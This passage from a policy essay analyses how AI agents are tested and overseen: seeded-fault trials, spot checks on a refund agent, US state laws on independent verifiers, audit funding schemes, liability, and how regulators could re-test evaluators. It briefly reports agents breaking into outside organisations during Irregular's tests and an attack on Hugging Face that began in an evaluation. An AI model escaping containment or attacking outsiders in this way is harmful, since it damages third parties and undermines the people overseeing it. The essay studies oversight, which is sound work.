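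Small buyers can also join together. Ten shops that use the same payment software could share one copied system and one set of planted faults, and each write their own policy scenarios. Together they might spend $300,000 a year and be an important customer for most vendors. The contract has to allow sharing, because standard terms may not. Coval's *Terms of Service*, for example, give customers a revocable right to use its platform, which they can't transfer or sublicense. A liability limit of one year's fees would rise to $300,000, but the shops would have to divide that sum if the vendor missed a fault that affected all ten.

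A small buyer could also become a design partner. In Common Paper's data, 37% of design-partner agreements commit the vendor to build features the customer asks for, and 49% include a discount on a later subscription. Most also commit the customer to help with marketing, such as by acting as a reference. The buyer should refuse those commitments, because it would find it awkward to criticise a product it had publicly recommended.

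The shop could also hire a second vendor. If two vendors each found 65% of faults independently, together they would find 88%, but they would also flag 28% of sound agents. Their results probably won't be independent, though. In Sion and April's study, which used 46 seeded faults, an AI verifier that started afresh found more faults than the builder's own tests, but using a verifier from a different AI company didn't improve detection further. The shop can measure the overlap by giving both vendors the same 60 versions. If the second vendor finds seven of the 14 faults that the first one missed, the pair will have found 33, which meets the detection threshold. But if it also flags one sound version that the first didn't, the pair exceeds the limit on false alarms.

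### Starting with small refunds

The shop can also limit what the agent does. Suppose 6,000 of its monthly refunds are for $30 or less. The shop could let the agent issue these alone and have staff check a random one in 20, or 300 a month. If the agent mishandles 1% of refunds, the checks have a 95% chance of revealing at least one mistake in the first month. By the end of that month, the agent will have made about 60 mistakes, which cost at most $1,800 if none costs more than $30.

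The payment system has to enforce the refund limit and should also block repeat refunds, because an agent may fail to follow its instructions. The limit doesn't protect customers' data, so the shop should remove the agent's access to card details before the launch.

People should do the checking. Zhang and colleagues mention a batch of 100 live rounds with their food-ordering agent in which an automated judge reported no failures but people found 23 defects. An automated monitor can add to the random checks, but the shop shouldn't let it choose which refunds people look at.

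### Buying, building or learning from real use

The shop could also build its own tests. Many payment companies offer a free test mode, which saves some of the work of copying their software, though it may not reproduce time-outs or old orders. Suppose six months of an engineer's time costs $75,000, having finance staff write 400 scenarios costs $8,000, and upkeep costs $25,000 a year. Whether it builds or buys, the shop should run a $9,000 seeded-fault trial every year, because its own tests could be as weak as a vendor's.

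| Route | First year | Three years | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy the tests | $59,000 | $177,000 | The shop depends on the vendor to keep the copy accurate |
| Build them in-house | $92,000 | $160,000 | The tests may become useless if the engineer leaves |
| Start with small refunds and no simulation | $67,000 | $202,000 | Customers suffer from the mistakes, and rare faults take months to appear |

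The cost of the last route is the staff time spent approving the other 14,000 refunds each month, so it falls if the shop raises the limit. None of the figures includes the cost of the spot checks, which every route needs, or of the agent's mistakes.

With these numbers, building is cheaper only if the shop uses the tests into a third year. A company with several agents would recover the cost sooner, because the agents could share the copied systems. If the shop builds its own tests, the people who set up the agent shouldn't write them, since they would probably overlook the same things they missed during setup. A shop with 500 refunds a month should neither build nor buy tests, because approving every refund, at a minute each, costs $200 a month.

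In this example, the shop does best by both buying and starting small. The agent begins with refunds of up to $30 while the vendor writes the missing permission scenarios. In the second trial, the vendor finds 34 of 40 new faults and wrongly flags two of 20 sound versions. If the shop's own agent then passes the same test, the chance that it has a serious fault falls to about 7%, below the 10% limit. The shop signs a one-year contract that includes terms on logs, incident notices and unannounced faults, and still limits liability to $50,000. It raises the agent's refund limit to $100 only after the agent has passed and a month of spot checks has found no serious problems.

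## What a regulator can require

The shop's contract doesn't help the next shop that considers the same vendor. A regulator can impose terms that a small buyer couldn't negotiate. The regulator has to decide whether testing is compulsory, who may test, who chooses and pays the tester, what companies must disclose, and who is liable when a tested agent causes harm.

US legislators began making these choices in 2026. Several of their measures concern independent verification organizations (IVOs), bodies that a government designates or licenses to assess AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues list eight US measures as of October 2026, five of them enacted. The table leaves out an Ohio bill for a voluntary licence and adds a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress.

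| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main provisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The state will designate IVOs, but nobody has to use one |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted in September | From 2029, auditors must register before doing audits that state law makes necessary |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted in May | A pilot with up to five approved IVOs; companies volunteer |
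| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July; audits start in 2028 | A yearly outside audit of the largest developers |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in April | A study of whether IVOs would be useful |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced in July | Assessments every six months by IVOs with a federal licence |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft from June | Twice-yearly audits by IVOs with a federal licence |
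| Anthropic's draft (federal) | Politico published it in October | Evaluators need no licence |

### Whether testing is compulsory

None of the five enacted laws yet requires anyone to undergo a test or audit. Illinois will be the first state to require an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

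The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has met the act's requirements, which include following its own published plan for managing catastrophic risk. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), this means a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The auditor doesn't have to run an agent or inspect a testing environment, so a developer that follows its plan could pass even if its tests are poor.

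California and Connecticut rely on persuasion. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly leaves developers and deployers free to ignore independent verification organizations (IVOs). Connecticut offers "evidentiary support" in civil cases to companies that pass verification, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Anthropic's draft, which has a threshold similar to Illinois's, would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk.

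Compulsory testing makes most sense where an agent can harm people who have no contract with its owner. A shop whose agent overpays refunds loses its own money, so it already has an incentive to test. The organisations that agents attacked during Irregular's tests could not rely on that incentive to protect them. Containment is therefore a better candidate for a legal requirement than refund accuracy.

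Kalkar and colleagues would also decide whether an independent evaluation is needed for each use of a model, rather than for the model as a whole. They point out that one model might both draft emails and screen job applicants, and only the screening might need an evaluation. Their criteria include how severe and reversible the harm is, how much the system does on its own and whether people can contest its decisions.

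### Who may test

Under AB 1405, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California from 2029 without registering. The definition, given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers only audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so it excludes the shop's test of its refund agent.

Registration requires no examination. An auditor pays a fee and describes its business, its certifications and the standards it applies. It must also explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid, and the state will publish this explanation with trade secrets removed. A buyer could learn more from the explanation than from the registration number, which auditors must display in their advertising.

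SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), and procedures for suspending them, for example over conflicts of interest or lapses in cybersecurity. Applicants must name the benchmarks, technologies and methods they plan to use.

Anthropic's draft would let evaluators work without a licence. Licensing could shut out small groups with new methods and protect whoever gets licensed first. But clients have trouble judging evaluators for themselves. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* quotes Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, saying that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Fathom sponsored SB 813 and Brown's firm sells assurance, so both would benefit from official recognition, but the shop had the same problem Brown describes.

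### Who chooses and pays the tester

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Both California laws also allow the assessed company to pay. Illinois and SB 813 forbid fees that depend on the result, though the auditor may still hope for another contract.

Illinois also bars anyone from auditing a developer if either has a financial interest in the other. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text of the bill, doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares would presumably count, but selling a developer $12 million of training environments every year may not, in which case the vendor could audit that developer.

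Under AB 1405, an auditor can't take on an audit if a business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It also can't judge a system or assessment that it designed for the same client, so a vendor that built a developer's testing system couldn't audit that system.

The law also bars individuals from discussing a job with a company while they are auditing it. This rule would have excluded the METR evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law doesn't include this restriction, so an auditor could apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

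### What companies must disclose

Illinois developers will have to publish a summary of the audit and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving the report. The state will also get a redacted copy. The report must list the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest.

In California, the auditor's report under AB 1405 goes to the audited company rather than the public. It must describe what the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in evidence or access. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years.

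Illinois developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours. According to Latham & Watkins, these involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The break-ins during Irregular's tests probably wouldn't have qualified, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. A rule that covered any unauthorised access to an outside system during a test would have applied to them.

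Kalkar and colleagues suggest that evaluators should be able to report "insufficient evidence" as a formal result. Otherwise a company could withhold the most worrying material and still get a clean report.

### Whether any law reaches the vendor

None of the five enacted laws directly regulates a company that only sells testing environments. A vendor that also issues judgements might have to register in California, but only for audits that state law requires.

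California could still regulate vendors indirectly. SB 813 requires applicants for IVO status to name their technologies and methods, so the agency could ask them for evidence that these work, such as the results of a seeded-fault trial, the date of the last check for drift and a log of blocked connections. AB 1405 lets the agency add professional standards of competence for registered auditors. Evaluators would then have to get this evidence from their vendors, and the legislature wouldn't need to pass another law.

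The pressure would be weak at first, because developers who buy training material spend far more on environments than evaluators do. A law could instead require every vendor to give buyers a short statement listing the version of the software it copied, the grader's measured error rates and any escapes. A vendor that already does these checks could prepare the statement in a day or two.

### The European Union's approach

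The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. Before selling a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, a company has to check it against the Act's requirements for accuracy, record-keeping, human oversight and other matters. This check is called a conformity assessment. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the company does it itself. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, mainly check some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

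A company usually chooses and pays its notified body. But the notified body must be independent of both the company and its competitors, which is stricter than AEF-1. If the company's own tests don't satisfy the notified body, the notified body must run adequate tests itself. This is closer to an audit of the testing than anything in the Illinois law.

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for most listed uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A buyer should confirm which date applies before relying on a vendor's claim of conformity. Handling refunds is not a listed use, so the shop's agent wouldn't need an assessment whichever date applies.

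Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later, and can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that the Act's voluntary Code of Practice also describes when a developer needs outside assessors. These duties apply to developers, and the Act has no separate rules for companies that sell testing environments.

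### A common fund for evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues want companies to pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. They base this partly on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies and is funded by compulsory fees from those companies. Drug makers have similarly paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992.

Under the proposal, a law would make AI companies pay into a fund in advance, with fees based on their size and the complexity of the evaluation. An administrator independent of both companies and evaluators would manage the money, and a public body would approve its budget. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block.

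To get work, an evaluator would submit a plan that states the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence the evaluator needs. A committee would discard inadequate plans before comparing prices, and could rotate the work among qualified evaluators. The company could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest or missing qualifications, but couldn't pick a replacement. The fund would pay the evaluator after each part of the work, and the amount wouldn't depend on how many failures the evaluator found.

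Koivula and Tlaie had proposed a simpler fund a year earlier. Leading developers would contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million each at the time. The fund would select and pay the assessors, and replace each company's assessors after a set period. In their German precedent, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers after a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865. The association grew into the first of the TÜV inspection companies.

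The businessmen were worried about their own boilers, but much of the harm from AI may fall on people other than its developers. Contributions to Koivula and Tlaie's fund would also be voluntary at first, with the developers' own association providing the initial money, so a developer that disliked an assessment could stop contributing. Kalkar and colleagues see the same weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still depends on the company for further funding.

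A levy of this size could pay for tests of the leading models. Five developers would together contribute $50 million to $250 million a year. If each released a model every two months, that would provide $1.7 million to $8.3 million for each of the 30 releases a year. But testing 10,000 deployers' agents at the shop's price of $50,000 each would cost $500 million, at least twice what the developers would contribute, so deployers would have to contribute too. Kalkar and colleagues expect them to do so eventually.

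The fund could also pay for bad tests. In Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, payment depends on whether certified staff followed the approved plan, so an evaluator that carries out a weak plan still gets its full fee. The Gujarat experiment combined central payment with independent re-checks and, later, a bonus for accuracy. Kalkar and colleagues also propose quality reviews and proficiency tests, and an evaluator with poor results could lose future work. An evaluator would have a more immediate reason to test well if part of each fee depended on how many planted faults it found.

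The committee is another weak point. If only three firms are qualified for a job, the committee's members will soon know all of them and may keep choosing the one that causes the least trouble. Drawing lots among the adequate plans would be harder to manipulate. One of the paper's authors, Rumman Chowdhury, runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, which could gain from wider demand for evaluations, though not from the limits the paper proposes for evaluators.

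### Objections and replies

Compulsory testing is hardest on small firms because much of the cost is fixed. A $50,000 test costs a shop with $5 million in sales 1% of its revenue, but a retailer with $500 million in sales only 0.01%. Illinois avoids this problem by exempting all but the largest developers, but a ten-person company can still sell an agent that does serious harm. A regulator could instead exempt low-risk uses, or let a small firm replace the test with a spending limit and random checks by staff.

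Small evaluators face high costs too. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, OpenAI gave METR the $400,000 of free credits it used to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and the credits paid for a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Few nonprofits could buy that much computing themselves. A common fund could pay for it, so that evaluators wouldn't need gifts from the companies they investigate.

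Expertise is also scarce. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as Illinois auditors at first, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety and AI researchers may never have done a formal audit. According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of AB 1405 "premature" for lack of objective standards. The Chamber warned that a registry without them would encourage poor audits and create distrust.

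The Chamber's argument is strong against a law that makes every agent pass a general test, since nobody yet knows what that test should contain. It is weaker against a registry that requires auditors to describe their methods and conflicts of interest. Evaluators can already check versions, logs and outgoing connections competently. Under the laws, they have until 2028 or 2029 to learn the rest, and firms will train more people once they know that customers must buy the service.

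A regulator can also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the companies it regulates. SB 813 requires the state's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers know how tests go wrong, and a company will object to a rule that favours its rival. But all the companies may prefer easy rules. Kalkar and colleagues would have separate bodies write the standards, run the tests, oversee the testers and handle the payments. This would make capture harder, though each body would be hiring from the same small group of experts.

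Official approval can also do harm by making buyers careless. Suppose the refund agent has a 30% chance of a serious fault, which would cost the shop $80,000 before staff checks caught it after a month. The expected loss is $24,000. The agent is then certified by a test that lowers the chance of a fault to 15%, and the shop stops its checks. A fault now lasts three months and costs $240,000, so the expected loss rises to $36,000.

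California's answer is to state on the agency's website that designation or registration isn't an endorsement, but few people will read this. It would probably help more to print the limits on the certificate itself, including the version tested, the expiry date and the checks the deployer still has to do.

### Liability as an alternative

A regulator could also leave testing to companies and make them pay for the harm they cause. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has reason to buy whatever tests prevent them most cheaply, and it knows more about its agents than a regulator does. The regulator doesn't have to decide in advance what a good environment looks like.

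On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The attack began in a cybersecurity evaluation, so the court could end up deciding what precautions a developer owes to outsiders when it tests a dangerous agent. A ruling for California would also affect vendors, because developers would want proof of containment before using a vendor's environments.

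The case also shows how much liability depends on luck. The victim was a well-known company and OpenAI had acknowledged the attack, so the state knew whom to sue and why. But most of the organisations attacked during Irregular's tests remain anonymous.

A small vendor may also be unable to pay for the damage it causes. Suppose a vendor has $5 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $20 million of damage. Eliminating that risk is worth up to $200,000 a year to society, but the vendor can lose only what it has, so it would rationally spend no more than $50,000. Compulsory insurance would close much of the gap if the insurer charged careless vendors more.

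Companies' incentives also depend on how a test result affects a lawsuit. An early version of SB 813 would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A certificate would have been valuable even if the test was weak, much as private ratings were to life insurers. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case. The injured person can still argue that the test was poor, so companies have a reason to keep evidence of its quality.

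Other measures do more to protect the companies or their evaluators. The federal discussion draft would shield IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, which would encourage firms to enter the market but remove a reason to be careful. In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A missing audit report is easy to spot, so even a modest fine may ensure that developers hire an auditor, but it will do less to ensure that the audit is thorough.

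Liability and regulation work better together. People can't sue over a failure they never hear about, and a court can't judge a test if the vendor has deleted the logs. Rules on keeping logs and notifying victims would make lawsuits more practical, even if the state didn't prescribe any tests.

### How a regulator could audit an environment

Kalkar and colleagues propose that the oversight body review a random sample of evaluations, along with those that have high stakes or have drawn credible complaints. Reviewing paperwork is not enough to check an environment, so a regulator could also re-test a sample of results, plant faults, and compare the evaluator's predictions with what happened later.

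Re-testing works best in stages, because a score can be wrong for several reasons. Suppose a vendor reports that the refund agent passed 98% of 200 tasks. The regulator first has experts regrade the saved transcripts, and the rate falls to 95%. It then reruns the tasks in the vendor's environment, and the rate stays at 95%, so the original runs weren't unusually lucky. Finally, it runs the tasks in the payment company's own test system, and the rate falls to 88%. About three points of the vendor's score came from a lenient grader and seven from the vendor's environment being too easy. These checks require the saved agent, the starting records and the logs, so the regulator has to require vendors to keep them.

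The regulator can test vendors by posing as an ordinary customer and submitting agents with planted faults. Forensic laboratories similarly hide proficiency tests among real cases. Suppose the regulator sends each vendor 20 faulty agents a year and expects it to find at least 14. A vendor that detects 80% of faults would meet this standard about 91% of the time, and one that detects half would meet it about 6% of the time. The regulator should also include some sound agents.

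This would be cheap for a public body. At $50 per agent, the cost of the runs in the shop's trial, sending 20 faulty and ten sound agents to each of 35 vendors would cost about $52,500 a year. Building the agents and adapting them to each vendor's software would cost more, but the regulator could reuse much of the work. If it published the detection rates, every small buyer would get a number that the shop spent $9,000 to measure.

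Planted faults resemble the problems a regulator already worries about, so the regulator also needs to learn from real use. It could require evaluators to state an upper limit on an agent's failure rate before launch, and deployers to check a random sample of the agent's work afterwards. If the limit was 0.6%, a sample of 3,000 refunds handled by the agent should contain no more than about 18 mistakes. Finding 30 or more would be strong evidence that the limit was wrong, since that would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the limit were right.

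One bad prediction could mean that customers changed or that the deployer altered the agent, but a pattern of bad predictions is harder to explain that way. If an evaluator gives 95% limits for 40 agents, about two should perform worse than their limits. Eight or more would do so by chance less than once in 1,000 times. These figures are approximate, because agents with bad test results seldom launch, and some that do launch were lucky in the test. The regulator can allow for this by comparing evaluators, and should start its re-tests with those whose limits fail most often.
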